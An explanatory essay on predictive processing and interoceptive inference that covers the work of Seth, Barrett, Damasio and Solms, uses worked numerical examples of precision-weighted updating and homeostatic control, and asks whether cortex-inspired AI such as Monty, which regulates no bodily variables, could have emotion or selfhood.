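# Interoceptive inference and cortex-inspired AI: does a mind need a body to regulate?

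## Predicting the world and predicting the body

Many neuroscientists think of the brain as an organ of prediction. On this view, called predictive processing, the brain has no direct access to the causes of its sensory signals. It keeps a model of those causes, uses the model to predict the next signals, and corrects the model when its predictions are wrong. Researchers developed the idea mainly for vision and movement. Some later applied it to the inside of the body, and a few argued that emotion and the sense of self begin there. Some developers of cortex-inspired AI have modeled only the outside world.

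A woman feeling for her cup of tea in a cold kitchen illustrates both kinds of prediction. She reaches behind a cereal box, and her fingers meet a curved wall that could belong to a cup, a bowl or a jar. When she slides them round and finds a handle, she knows it is the cup and which way it faces. Meanwhile, her body is losing heat to the room. The vessels in her skin narrow, she may begin to shiver, and her core stays close to 37°C. A theorist can describe both processes as prediction and correction, but a mistake about the cup only spills some tea, whereas a large enough fall in body temperature would kill her.

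Physiologists divide the senses involved into three groups. Exteroception is sensing the outside world, as in sight, hearing and touch. Interoception is sensing the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, temperature, blood sugar and breathing. Proprioception is sensing the position and movement of one's own body parts, which is how she knows where her hand is behind the box. Ceunen, Vlaeyen and Van Diest (2016), in *On the Origin of Interoception*, trace these terms to the physiologist Charles Sherrington in the early twentieth century and find that the boundaries between them have since changed. Sherrington classed warmth and pain as exteroceptive, but many researchers now class them as interoceptive. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2021), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, give the anatomical reason: these signals travel to the brain on thin fibres with little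 or no insulation, in a spinal tract that also carries signals from the organs.

The warmth of a cup of tea can tell the brain about both the world and the body. The brain can use the same signal from the fingertips to estimate how hot the tea is and how cold the hand is getting. Sorting signals by receptor can't distinguish these two uses, so it is more useful to ask what the brain is estimating from the signal.

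A robot that tracks its own joints does sense its own body through proprioception, which *The Importance of Sensory Processing in Mental Health* (2019) places midway between the inward and the outward senses. But this does not close the gap between a person and a robot, because the theories in dispute concern how well the body is doing, and proprioception measures only its position. An elbow bent at ninety degrees gives the same reading whether the arm is warm or frostbitten.

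### One update, worked through

A prediction error is the difference between the expected signal and the one that arrived. How far an error should shift an estimate depends on precision, the reliability assigned to a signal or a prediction (formally, the inverse of its variance). *Metacognitive Feelings*, a paper on predictive processing, illustrates precision with a driver who can rely on her eyes on a clear road by day but in fog at night relies on her memory of the bends.

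Suppose the woman expects the tea to be at 50°C, and her expectation has a precision of 1. A sensor on the cup reads 60°C, with a precision of 3. The error is 10 degrees. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, write out the rule for combining the two, which in words is:

new estimate = old estimate + (sensor precision ÷ (old precision + sensor precision)) × error

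Here the new estimate is 50 + (3 ÷ 4) × 10, or 57.5°C. It moves three quarters of the way towards the reading because the sensor has three quarters of the total precision. If the precisions were swapped, the estimate would move only to 52.5°C. The precisions also add up, so the new estimate has a precision of 4 and is harder to shift than the old one. A second reading of 60°C would bring it to about 58.6°C.

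This form of the rule assumes that noise follows a bell curve, that the sensor reports temperature directly, and that the tea does not cool between readings. On the predictive account, the brain does something similar at many levels at once, with each level predicting the activity of the level below and receiving the error in return. How far real brains work this way is uncertain. Anil Seth, one of the theory's main proponents, granted in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015) that experiments had so far given it only circumstantial support.

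The rule works equally well whatever the number represents, whether the position of a handle or the temperature of the blood. Much of the theory's appeal comes from this generality.

### Revising the prediction or changing the world

The woman can get rid of the error by revising her belief about the tea, as above, or by adding cold milk until the tea cools to the 50°C she predicted. Active inference means reducing error both by revising the prediction and by acting to bring about the predicted signal.

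In Seth's account of movement, the brain reaches for a cup by predicting the signals that the arm would send if it were already there, and reflexes then move the arm until those signals arrive. The brain must briefly give little weight to the evidence that the arm has not moved, or it would correct the prediction and the arm would stay still. Seth also includes actions that test a guess. When the woman slides her fingers round to look for a handle, she is choosing the movement that will best show whether the object is a cup or a jar.

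Revising the expectation is a poor option for body temperature. Suppose her brain expects 37°C and senses 36°C. If it revised this expectation as it did the one about the tea, it would come to expect something nearer 36°C, the error would shrink, and she would go on cooling. *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy* (Manjaly and Iglesias, 2020) says that the brain "defends" such beliefs instead of altering them.

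Stephan and colleagues show how small a change in the mathematics will produce a defended belief. They fix the expected value and its precision, so that no reading can alter either, and let the error drive action. For a sensor that reports the variable directly, their control rule comes to:

action = −(precision of the expectation) × (sensed value − expected value)

At 36°C, the rule gives a push towards warmth of 1 unit if the precision is 1, and 4 units if it is 4. A narrow permitted range counts as high precision here, so the variables with the least room for error get the fastest correction. Blood oxygen has a very narrow range and blood pressure a wider one.

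In the formula for the tea, "expected" refers to a forecast that a good reading should correct, but in the formula for the blood it refers to a requirement. The theory calls both of them beliefs by convention, and in that sense a thermostat's setting is also a belief.

Seth also points out that an unexpected level of blood sugar or oxygen is likely to be bad for an animal, whereas an unexpected sight is often harmless and sometimes welcome, since animals learn by exploring. He adds that an animal can correct an internal error either inside its body or by acting on the world. When blood sugar falls, the body can break down stored fat, or the animal can find something to eat.

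### Variables that must stay within limits

In 1929, the physiologist Walter Cannon gave the name homeostasis to the way the body keeps its vital quantities stable. In the simplest form of homeostasis, a deviation triggers its own correction. When blood oxygen drops, for example, sensors detect the drop and breathing speeds up.

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), used the term "essential variable" for a quantity that a system must keep within limits to survive. He wrote that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is a trivial change, but that if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon be dead. Essential variables are also linked, so when a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too and its body temperature falls.

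Ashby thought that an observer could identify an animal's essential variables without any prior theory of life. The observer would start members of a species from many different states and watch what happened. Large disturbances in some variables fade, but in the essential ones they grow until the animal becomes something very different from what it was. Ashby admitted that the line between the two is not sharp and asked only for a rough order of importance. By his definition, an animal survives when its behaviour "takes no essential variable outside given limits".

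Ashby was less strict about where the organism stops. A mechanic's artificial arm can count as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with, and to the cerebral cortex, the tongue is as much a part of the environment as the bread is. If he is right, a variable is essential because the system's survival depends on it, not because it lies under the skin. A thermostat may hold a water bath at 37°C, but that temperature is not an essential variable for the thermostat, because the thermostat is not harmed if the bath goes cold.

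Most regulation in animals begins before a deviation occurs, as when a person puts on a coat before going out. Regulating the body by anticipating its needs is called allostasis, a term Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced in 1988. In *Allostasis* (2011), Sterling argues that homeostasis was the wrong idea from the start, because correcting errors after the fact is inefficient and because the purpose of regulation is survival and reproduction, which often require the body's internal conditions to change.

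Not all physiologists accept that the word "allostasis" was needed. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, point out that Cannon deliberately chose a prefix for "homeostasis" that means "similar" rather than "same", and they report the complaint that allostasis only repackages what homeostasis already covered. They also give an example of how the choice of concept changes the way researchers interpret data. Blood glucose dips shortly before a meal. A researcher thinking in terms of feedback sees a shortage that makes the animal eat, while one thinking in terms of anticipation sees the body lowering its glucose to make room for the rise that the meal will bring. Correcting and anticipating are different processes, so it helps to have a word for each.

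Stephan and colleagues put both into one small simulation. A bodily variable had a set point of 1 and underwent disturbances of size 1.5. After the first disturbance, the system raised its set point to 2 ahead of the second, and the variable stayed far from the danger threshold. Before a third disturbance, whose direction was unpredictable, the system raised the precision of its expectation from 1 to 4. The variable then recovered much faster, but sensory noise made it jitter more. Stephan and colleagues supplied the forecasts themselves, so the simulation shows how a forecast could steer a reflex, but not how a brain would form that forecast.

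Forecasting alone is not allostasis, though. A weather model predicts temperatures all day long, and there is none that it has to maintain.

### What "self" and "emotion" can mean

Theorists who connect selfhood with the body do not always mean the same thing by selfhood. The woman in the kitchen feels cold and a little tired, which is bodily feeling. She takes the hand behind the box to be hers, which is body ownership. She sees the kitchen from one place, which is her viewpoint. She has a sense of agency, of being the one who moves her arm, which she would lose if somebody else lifted it for her. She also has a life story, in which she made this tea ten minutes ago and has a train to catch.

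One sense of self can change while another stays the same. In the rubber hand illusion, a participant watches an experimenter stroke an artificial hand while the participant's real hand is stroked in time with it. Many people come to feel that the artificial hand is part of their body. On Seth's reading, sight and touch agree with each other and together outweigh proprioception. The illusion changes the participant's sense of body ownership without changing their life story. So a finding about one sense of self does not automatically apply to the others. A robot whose model places objects relative to its camera has a viewpoint in a minimal sense, but that does not show whether it feels anything.

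"Emotion" is just as loose. It can mean a change in the body, such as a racing heart, the judgement that something is dangerous, or the feeling itself. Seth mostly means the feeling. The difference matters because much regulation is never felt. *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* (2026) points out that people can notice a pounding heart or laboured breathing but not the acidity of their blood, which the nervous system also tracks. Anyone who grounds feeling in regulation therefore needs to explain why only some regulation is felt.

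Intelligence is the ability to model a situation, solve problems and reach goals. It is distinct from conscious experience, which means that there is something it is like to be the system. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger but could not find a cup behind a cereal box. Whether a machine could be intelligent without being conscious is disputed. Computational functionalists hold that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material, while biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems.

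Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project has built a system, Monty, that learns about objects by sensing, moving and sensing again, much as a hand learns about a cup. Monty has no internal variable that it must keep within bounds. Seth, by contrast, derives emotion and the embodied self from predicting and controlling the body's condition. In *We Are Beast Machines*, an essay in Nautilus, he asks why that condition should be built into conscious life "from the ground up". If he is right that it is, Monty could become very capable and still lack what some theorists treat as the root of experience, because it predicts only through sensorimotor loops.

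## Seth and Barrett: emotion and selfhood as regulation of the body

### From James to a best guess

The idea that emotion begins in the body is much older than predictive processing. In 1884, the American psychologist William James argued that a walker who sees a bear trembles first, and that his feeling of such bodily changes is the fear. This reversed the common-sense order, in which the walker feels afraid and then trembles and runs. James thought that if we imagined a strong fear without the pounding heart, shallow breath and weak legs, only a cold judgement of danger would remain, which nobody would call fear. The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory a year later, and psychologists usually call the idea the James–Lange theory.

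A heart can pound for many reasons, though, such as climbing stairs or hearing good news. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that bodily arousal becomes a particular emotion only when the person interprets it. In their view, someone whose heart is pounding might feel fear near a bear but excitement at a party. Psychologists call this a two-factor theory because an emotion requires both arousal and an interpretation of the situation.

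In 2013, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued that the brain has no more direct access to the body than to the world, and must infer the state of both from ambiguous signals. James had assumed that the brain simply perceives the state of the body. In Seth's account, which he calls interoceptive inference, an emotion is the brain's best guess about the causes of signals from inside the body.

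In *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood*, part of his 2015 paper on the cybernetic brain, Seth explains how this changes the two-factor theory. He replaces its two layers with many levels of prediction, from heart rate up to the thought that this is a bear, and draws no line between physiology and thinking. He also claims that the content of the brain's predictions about the body at a given moment is the content of the emotion. This is a stronger claim than the one most people would accept, that expectations affect feelings, so that a patient who expects an injection to hurt may find it more painful.

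### How a prediction becomes a set point

In Seth's account of reaching for a cup, reflexes carry out the brain's predictions about the arm. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, explain bodily regulation in the same way, replacing signals from the arm with signals from the organs. (Karl Friston, of University College London, developed much of the mathematics of active inference.) The brain sends down a prediction of, say, blood pressure. Lower centres compare it with the incoming signal, and the difference drives the autonomic nerves, which control the heart, blood vessels and glands without deliberate effort.

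Seth and Friston use blushing as an example. The brain predicts the internal signals that go with embarrassment, and a reflex widens the blood vessels until those signals arrive. Signals from the body also keep revising the predictions. Seth and Friston therefore argue that bodily change and emotion continually produce each other, rather than the bodily change coming first and the emotion following, as James held.

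Some numbers show how a prediction can act as a set point. Suppose the woman in the cold kitchen has a brain that predicts a core temperature of 37.0°C with a precision of 9, while her sensors report 36.0°C with a precision of 1. The updating rule gives:

new estimate = 37.0 + (1 ÷ 10) × (36.0 − 37.0) = 36.9°C

The estimate has barely moved and is still 0.9°C above the signal. Shivering, rather than further thought, will remove this error. As her muscles produce heat, the sensed temperature and the estimate both rise to 37.0°C, and the error disappears. If the precisions had been swapped, the estimate would have dropped to 36.1°C, leaving an error of only 0.1°C to drive the shivering, and she would have kept cooling.

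This protects her for only one reading. If each new estimate became the next prediction, as it did for the tea, nine readings of 36.0°C would lower the estimate to 36.5°C. So the prediction has to return to 37.0°C every time, which is why Stephan and colleagues held it fixed in their control rule.

No reading can shift this value, which makes it look like an ordinary set point, but calling it a prediction adds that higher levels of the brain's model can change it. For example, a person's blood pressure rises briefly as she stands up, which prevents her from fainting. In Seth and Friston's scheme, the brain's expectations about what she is about to do change the value, whereas a thermostat's setting changes only when somebody turns the dial.

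In this example, giving the signal little weight protects the prediction, but a reflex that ignored the signal would never start. Seth and Friston address this by letting precision differ between levels. When blood sugar falls and the low-level error has high precision, reflexes release stored glucose. If the brain lowers that precision, it holds back the reflex, and the person can prepare and eat a meal instead.

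It is less clear why anybody feels cold or hungry if the brain holds on to its predictions so firmly. In *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood*, Seth answers that a drop in blood sugar first revises some expectations, and that the person experiences the revised expectation as hunger. Lasting hunger is unexpected, so it produces errors at higher levels, and these set off the correction. *Losing Ourselves*, a paper on depersonalisation and meditation, instead treats hunger as the prediction error itself. The two accounts differ about the woman in the cold kitchen. The estimate of her temperature, 36.9°C, is almost normal, but the error of 0.9 of a degree is large, and she feels very cold. Seth can explain that by predictions alone only if higher-level expectations change much more than the temperature estimate does.

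### Control before accuracy

If the woman's core is at 36.0°C, an estimate of 36.9°C is wrong, and a brain built for accuracy should have relied on the sensor. Seth and Friston accept this because they think the main use of a model of the body is to control the body. They distinguish epistemic inference, which aims to find out what is there, as when the eyes move to the most informative part of a scene, from instrumental inference, which uses a model to keep a variable where it needs to be. Exploration has a much smaller role inside the body than outside it, because it would be dangerous to raise blood pressure too high just to see whether it comes down again.

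Accuracy still matters, since a brain that was badly wrong about the body could not control it. Seth and Friston cite Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 principle from cybernetics that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But the model only has to be accurate in ways that help with regulation.

In Nautilus, Seth illustrates control-oriented perception with a fielder catching a cricket ball. Expert fielders move so that the angle of their gaze up to the ball keeps increasing, but at a steadily decreasing rate. A fielder who does this will meet the ball without calculating where it will land. Seth thinks emotions work in a similar way. Fear of a bear is a perception of the body in the bear's presence, and it sets off the actions most likely to keep the essential variables within bounds, such as running and a faster heartbeat.

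A self-model can also help a system control its movements without helping it survive. Seth describes a four-legged robot, built by Josh Bongard and colleagues in 2006, that started with no information about its own shape. It made random movements, ranked candidate models of its body by how well they predicted the signals from its joints, and then chose the movements for which the best models' predictions differed most. It soon had a model good enough for walking, and when it lost a leg, it developed a new model and a new gait. Seth argues that a self-model succeeds by predicting the results of action, whether or not it is accurate. But the procedure did not depend on keeping any internal quantity within limits, so by Seth's own account of emotion, the robot had nothing that corresponds to fear or hunger.

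### Why the bodily self does not feel like a thing

In *Being a beast machine* (2018), Seth and Manos Tsakiris, a psychologist who studies how people come to experience a body as their own, extend the theory from emotion to selfhood. They argue that people experience being a self because they are living machines that must keep themselves going. This reverses the view the title refers to, Descartes's claim that animals were machines without minds. Seth and Tsakiris use instrumental inference to explain why the bodily self does not seem like an object and why it seems stable over time.

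Seth's explanation of the first feature starts with how people see objects. When a person looks at a coffee cup, her brain predicts how its appearance would change if she turned it or walked round it. Seth thinks these predictions make the cup look like a solid thing that exists independently of her. When her brain regulates her body, it needs to predict how her internal condition would change if she ran, ate or lay down, not how her organs would look from another angle. On this account, she experiences these predictions as things going well or badly. Seth repeats the point in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), contrasting the spatial character of vision with the good or bad feel of emotion.

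The match between function and feeling is suggestive, but the example of the fielder doesn't fit it well. Seth says that the fielder perceives something like the ball's "catchability". That may be true, but the ball surely still looks like a ball. If perception can serve control and still present an object, then serving control isn't enough to explain why the bodily self isn't experienced as an object. Some internal sensations, such as a stomach cramp, also have a fairly definite place and shape. Seth and Tsakiris allow for some of this, since they describe the bodily self as only partly unlike an object.

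The self's stability has a more direct explanation. Signals from inside the body repeat in cycles and vary little, and *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity* counts them among the sources of a person's sense of lasting through time. Regulation adds to this sense. A brain that readily accepted a change in its body would stop correcting it. To keep the body the same, the brain has to keep expecting it to be the same, so the self may seem steadier than it is. In *Catching sight of your self*, Seth says more generally that the self that seems to do the perceiving is itself a perception, or a collection of them. This explanation of stability covers only the bodily self, though, since a patient with severe amnesia may have a steady temperature and still lose her sense of her life as a continuous story.

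Seth and Tsakiris also make the larger claim that predictive perception is a generalisation of the biological need to stay alive, according to the paper's highlights as reprinted by Bownds (2018) in *Being a Beast Machine*. Seth's 2015 paper gives most of the reasoning. An organism's internal reflexes can protect its essential variables only for so long, because stores of fat and water run out. The organism must therefore act on the world, and to act well it has to infer what causes the signals from its eyes and ears. On this view, animals predict the world because they first had to regulate themselves. Seth suspects that a shapeless feeling of simply being alive underlies all other experience.

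This would explain why the brain might use the same machinery for the body and the world. But it is a claim about origins, and how something originated doesn't determine what it needs to work now. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal used them to fly, but keeping warm is not part of flying. To show that perception still depends on regulation, Seth needs evidence about how brains work today.

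### Barrett on how the brain makes an emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, came to a similar view through research on emotion. She also holds that the brain's first task is to run the body, which she compares to keeping a budget of water, salt, glucose and other resources. According to her theory of constructed emotion, emotions such as anger and fear arise from that work.

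In Barrett's theory, the brain constructs emotions from affect, a general feeling that varies in how pleasant it is and how activated the person is. *Applying the Theory of Constructed Emotion to Police Decision Making* attributes this generality to the signals from the organs, which carry rather coarse information. The theory's proponents suppose that people experience these signals in an equally coarse form. The brain turns unpleasant agitation into fear or anger by applying learned concepts, which are in effect predictions drawn from similar past situations. A woman's agitation in a dark alley becomes fear and prepares her to run. When a colleague takes credit for her work in a meeting, it becomes anger, and she may shout or go very quiet. Barrett concludes that anger has no single bodily signature, and she rejects the common view that evolution supplied a separate circuit for each basic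 emotion.

In 2015 Barrett and W. Kyle Simmons added an anatomical argument, the Embodied Predictive Interoception Coding model. According to their abstract, reprinted in *Interoception Disorder and Insular Cortex Abnormalities in Schizophrenia*, what people feel inside may consist largely of predictions about the body, which incoming signals only constrain. Most of the cortex has six layers. The fourth, which is full of small granule cells, is a main entry point for incoming signals and is thick in the visual cortex. Some older areas deep in the brain's folds have no distinct fourth layer and are called agranular, while others have only a faint one. These areas have large deep layers, which send signals to the rest of the brain. Barrett and Simmons infer that they are built mainly to send predictions. Areas with a well-developed fourth layer are better suited to receiving predictions, comparing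 them with the senses and returning the errors.

| Cortical area | Fourth layer | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the cingulate cortex, the front of the insula, the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, the entorhinal cortex | Absent or faint | Sends predictions to the organs, with copies to sensory and motor areas |
| Primary motor cortex | Weak | Sends predictions that move the muscles |
| Back of the insula (primary interoceptive cortex) | Present, but less developed than in vision | Receives signals from the body and compares them with the copies |
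| Primary visual, auditory and touch areas | Well developed | Receive predictions and return errors |

*Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, a later paper in the same line of work, describes the proposed route of a prediction from the deep layers of the areas in the first row, through the brainstem, to the spinal cord, where it helps to adjust the organs. Branches of the same nerve fibres carry copies of the prediction to the sensory areas, signalling in advance what the adjustment will feel like. Signals from the heart, lungs and gut travel up the vagus nerve and the spinal cord to the brainstem, and from there to the insula, a fold of cortex behind the temples. *Beyond heartbeats* warns against treating the insula as a single centre for interoception, because the brainstem has already begun to combine these signals and regulate the body in response.

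If this is right, predictions about the body affect much more than emotion. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* quotes Barrett and Simmons's observation that several of the agranular areas are among the most heavily connected parts of the brain. Barrett and Simmons suggest that these areas help to coordinate the activity that consciousness requires. The sensory areas of a hungry or frightened person's brain would then already be receiving predictions about her body as she saw and heard.

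Anatomists have good evidence for this wiring from about thirty years of tracing nerve fibres in monkeys and other mammals. Its function is less certain, because a fibre running from the cingulate cortex towards a sensory area would look the same under a microscope whether it carried a prediction about the body or simply made the area more responsive. To tell which, researchers have to record the signals while an animal or person is regulating a bodily state.

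Barrett and Seth agree on most of this. Seth and Friston adopt the argument from the missing fourth layer, and Seth cites Barrett and Simmons beside his own work. Barrett and Seth differ most over what makes a bodily state into a particular emotion. Barrett thinks learned concepts do, so a newborn can feel bad but can't yet feel angry, and people who grow up with different concepts may have different emotions. Seth gives learned emotion concepts no special role. He thinks the character of an emotion depends on predictions at every level, and above all on how the available actions would affect the body. He also wants to explain why there is an experience of being a self at all, which is less central to Barrett's theory of emotion.

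Seth and Barrett have also placed the comparison of prediction and signal in different parts of the insula. Barrett and Simmons propose that the front of the insula sends predictions and the back compares them with signals from the body. In 2013, Seth and Hugo Critchley called the front of the insula a natural place for the comparison, as *Increasing Our Insular World View* reports. Scientists could in principle settle this disagreement by measurement, unlike much else in the theory.

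Barrett's side of the theory also includes a proposal about illness, which Seth and Friston summarise. If hormonal or immune changes make the signals from the body noisy, the brain will give them less weight and rely more on its predictions. Because those predictions also serve as set points, the body drifts towards unsuitable values. Errors grow, the signals seem even less reliable, and the brain relies on its predictions still more. Eventually the person becomes exhausted and withdraws, as people do when they are ill, and this may be the beginning of a depression. Stephan and colleagues instead attribute depression to the brain's growing belief that it can't regulate the body. Both accounts begin with failed regulation, but only the first implies that depressed patients give too little weight to bodily signals.

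### A simulated heart and a spider

Most of the work described so far consists of verbal argument and diagrams. *In the Body's Eye* (Allen, Levy and colleagues, 2022) presents a working model in which predictions about the heart and about the world affect each other. At each step, a simulated subject receives a picture, either threatening (such as a spider) or harmless (such as flowers), and a signal from its heart, which is either contracting (systole) or refilling (diastole). The heart spends two steps refilling for each contraction when the subject is relaxed, but only one when the subject is aroused, which raises the share of time spent contracting from a third to a half.

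The modellers then made the subject's vision depend on its heartbeat. The picture is a good guide to what is there while the heart refills, but carries no information while it contracts. This simplifies an old finding that pressure sensors in the arteries dampen activity in the cortex at each beat, and Allen and colleagues present it as one working hypothesis among several. They also gave the subject a preference, in the technical sense of an outcome that it predicts and acts to bring about. It expects its heart to be contracting when it sees a spider and refilling when it sees flowers. These two assumptions conflict, because a relaxed heart gives more clear looks at the picture but the subject prefers a fast heart when it sees a spider. The best policy is therefore to stay relaxed until the evidence for a spider is strong.

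Allen and colleagues ran the model sixty times with different starting values. Each run began with fourteen steps of flowers and a steady heartbeat. A spider appeared on the fifteenth step, and the run continued for another 85 steps. In half the runs, they set the reliability of the heart signal to 0.5, which made it no more informative than a coin toss. They called this an interoceptive lesion.

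In the intact subjects, the spider raised the expected probability of another spider from about 25% to almost 65%. The heart sped up sharply and then gradually settled. In the calm period before the spider, the expected probability of a spider also rose by about five percentage points at every heart contraction and then fell back. This happens because the model assumes that things stay as they are with a probability of only 90% from one step to the next. If the subject is 95% sure that there are flowers in front of it and a contraction blocks its next look, its confidence in the flowers falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. The probability of a spider rises by the same 9 points, then drops again at the next clear look.

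The lesioned subjects reacted less to the spider, both in heart rate and in expectation. Because they could not tell which phase the heart was in, they could not tell whether sight was reliable when they saw the spider. Yet during the calm period they expected a spider more than the intact subjects did, by about 5 to 10 percentage points. Allen and colleagues compare this to a hallucination and suggest that poor information about the body may contribute to some real hallucinations.

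In further simulations, the researchers varied how much weight the model gave to its signals and its expectations. An ordinary subject had a heart rate of 63.5 beats a minute, compared with 59.5 for one with perfectly reliable heart signals and 84 for one with a strong prior expectation of being aroused. The pattern of variation between beats also differed. The researchers hope eventually to work backwards from a patient's heart recording to the settings that would produce it.

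The racing heart gives Seth and Barrett very little support, because the modellers wrote the link between spiders and contractions into the preferences. The false alarms are better evidence that the approach can be productive, since nobody specified them, but they depend on the assumption that each heartbeat briefly blinds the subject. Experiments on people give that assumption mixed support. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that some find that perception improves at a heartbeat and others that it gets worse. They argue that the direction of the effect should depend on the person's expectations and on how reliable the signals are. That may be true, but a model that can produce either result is hard to test until somebody measures those quantities independently.

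The simulated subject also comes to no harm if its heart contracts at the wrong time, so contraction is not an essential variable in Ashby's sense. The model shows how signals from the body could alter what someone expects to see. It leaves open whether regulating a body that can die adds anything to this, and whether any of it is felt.

### What researchers have tested

The theory's supporters concede that it goes beyond the evidence. In 2016, Seth and Friston wrote that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions was still lacking. Their case rested mainly on the assumption that the brain handles the body the same way it handles the world. Six years later, Allen and colleagues still described most of the work as conceptual.

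If Seth and Friston are right, signals descending from the agranular areas carry predictions about the body and act as set points, while signals ascending to those areas carry prediction errors. Emotional feelings should also follow the predictions more closely than the errors. To test these claims, they proposed brain scans fine enough to separate the layers of the cortex, and recordings from single nerves outside the brain.

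Olivia Harrison and colleagues tested part of this in 2021, in *Interoception of breathing and its relationship with anxiety*. Their participants learned which cues predicted that breathing in would become harder, while a powerful scanner recorded their brain activity. Activity at the front of the insula was related both to how certain the predictions were and to how wrong they were. The activity related to certainty differed between people with low and moderate anxiety. This is much more direct evidence than Seth and Friston had in 2016. It also suggests that the front of the insula deals with errors as well as predictions, as Seth and Critchley had proposed. But the participants were predicting a resistance that the apparatus produced, and the study did not show that a prediction in the brain acts as a set point and drives a reflex. The theory needs that step to explain how the brain regulates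 the body as well as how it perceives it.

Experiments with heartbeats and studies of patients with brain damage address the further question of whether feeling needs signals from the body at all.

Ignacio Cea raises an objection in *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) that more data of this kind would not answer. In dreamless sleep, the brain goes on predicting and adjusting heart rate, breathing and temperature, yet the sleeper feels nothing. Seth and Tsakiris explain the feeling of being a body by this sort of regulation, so they need to explain why it produces no feeling during dreamless sleep. Cea proposes dividing instrumental inference into conscious and unconscious forms. In the conscious form, the brain also adjusts the precision of bodily prediction errors from moment to moment to suit the situation, and it has a model of itself that extends into the future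 and includes actions it might take.

The remedy fits the difference between a sleeper and a woman deciding whether to put on a coat, but it also weakens the original claim. Both of them regulate their bodies, so the conscious one differs in having flexible weighting and a self-model that includes the future. Neither obviously requires a body that has to keep itself alive.

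## Damasio and Solms: feeling as a register of need

Seth and Barrett explain feeling as part of what the brain predicts. Antonio Damasio, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, and Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst at the University of Cape Town, start instead from an animal's needs. They think animals felt hunger, thirst and pain before any animal had a conscious picture of the world, and that sights and thoughts become conscious only in connection with such feelings.

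### Damasio on feeling and the self

A bacterium can sense a harmful chemical and swim away from it. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, accept that this behaviour is intelligent but deny that the bacterium feels anything, because it has no nervous system to represent its own condition. An animal with a nervous system can map its body, and it feels thirst when it runs short of water. For Damasio, thirst is the mental side of homeostasis, and it lets the animal choose how to respond instead of only reacting as a bacterium does.

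Damasio also derives the self from the brain's maps of the body. He calls the lowest level the protoself, which *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* describes as completely unconscious. A conscious self begins when the animal feels the state of its body. Those feelings, combined with images of its surroundings, give it a point of view. The woman in the cold kitchen sees her cup while feeling chilled and tired, and on this account the combination makes the sight hers. A robot's camera also records the cup from one place, but the robot has no point of view in Damasio's sense because no feeling accompanies the image.

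Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, trace feeling to the poorly insulated nerve fibres that carry signals from the organs. In mammals, about 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve have no myelin, and the rest have only a little. Myelin is the fatty insulation that covers most fibres serving sight, movement and thought. Without much of it, a fibre's signal can be altered along its length by chemicals in the surrounding tissue. A few parts of the brain also lack the usual barrier against substances in the blood. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. Singer and Damasio conclude that body and nervous system "comingle", and that feeling comes from both together. *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Damasio's book of that name, quotes his prediction that theories relying on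 the nervous system alone will probably fail.

This contradicts Seth, who holds that the brain has no direct access to the body. Carbon monoxide poisoning suggests that Seth is closer to right. The gas can kill a person without making her gasp, because the body's suffocation alarm responds mainly to carbon dioxide. Even a nerve fibre that lies bare in the tissue responds only to the chemicals for which it has receptors, so the brain has to infer the rest. Contact between nerve and flesh also can't be enough for feeling, since the same kind of fibre carries many signals about digestion that nobody feels.

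### Solms on competing needs

Solms agrees with Damasio that feelings register how well an animal is doing, but he explains them by what the nervous system does, not what it is made of. Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, begin with a single need. Moving away from its set point is unpleasant, moving back is pleasant, and the feeling stops at the set point. The goodness or badness exists only for the organism. A lack of oxygen in a burning building is bad for the person inside but not, as Solms has since put it, for the universe.

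Solms thinks feeling arises when an animal has several needs, cannot act on all of them at once and has no ready-made response. On his account, one need is not enough. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he denies that thermostats are conscious and points out that people never feel the regulation of their blood pressure.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen has missed two meals, and a pan on the stove starts to smoke. On a scale from 0 to 10, her need for food is 7 and her need for air is 4. If she stays and eats, her need for food will fall to 1. If she leaves, her need for air will fall to 0. The table shows the needs that would remain after each choice, both in this kitchen and in one that is only a little stuffy. A lower total is better.

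| Situation | Choice | Food | Air | Simple total | Total with air counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky kitchen | Stay and eat | 1 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| Smoky kitchen | Leave | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Stuffy kitchen | Stay and eat | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Stuffy kitchen | Leave | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

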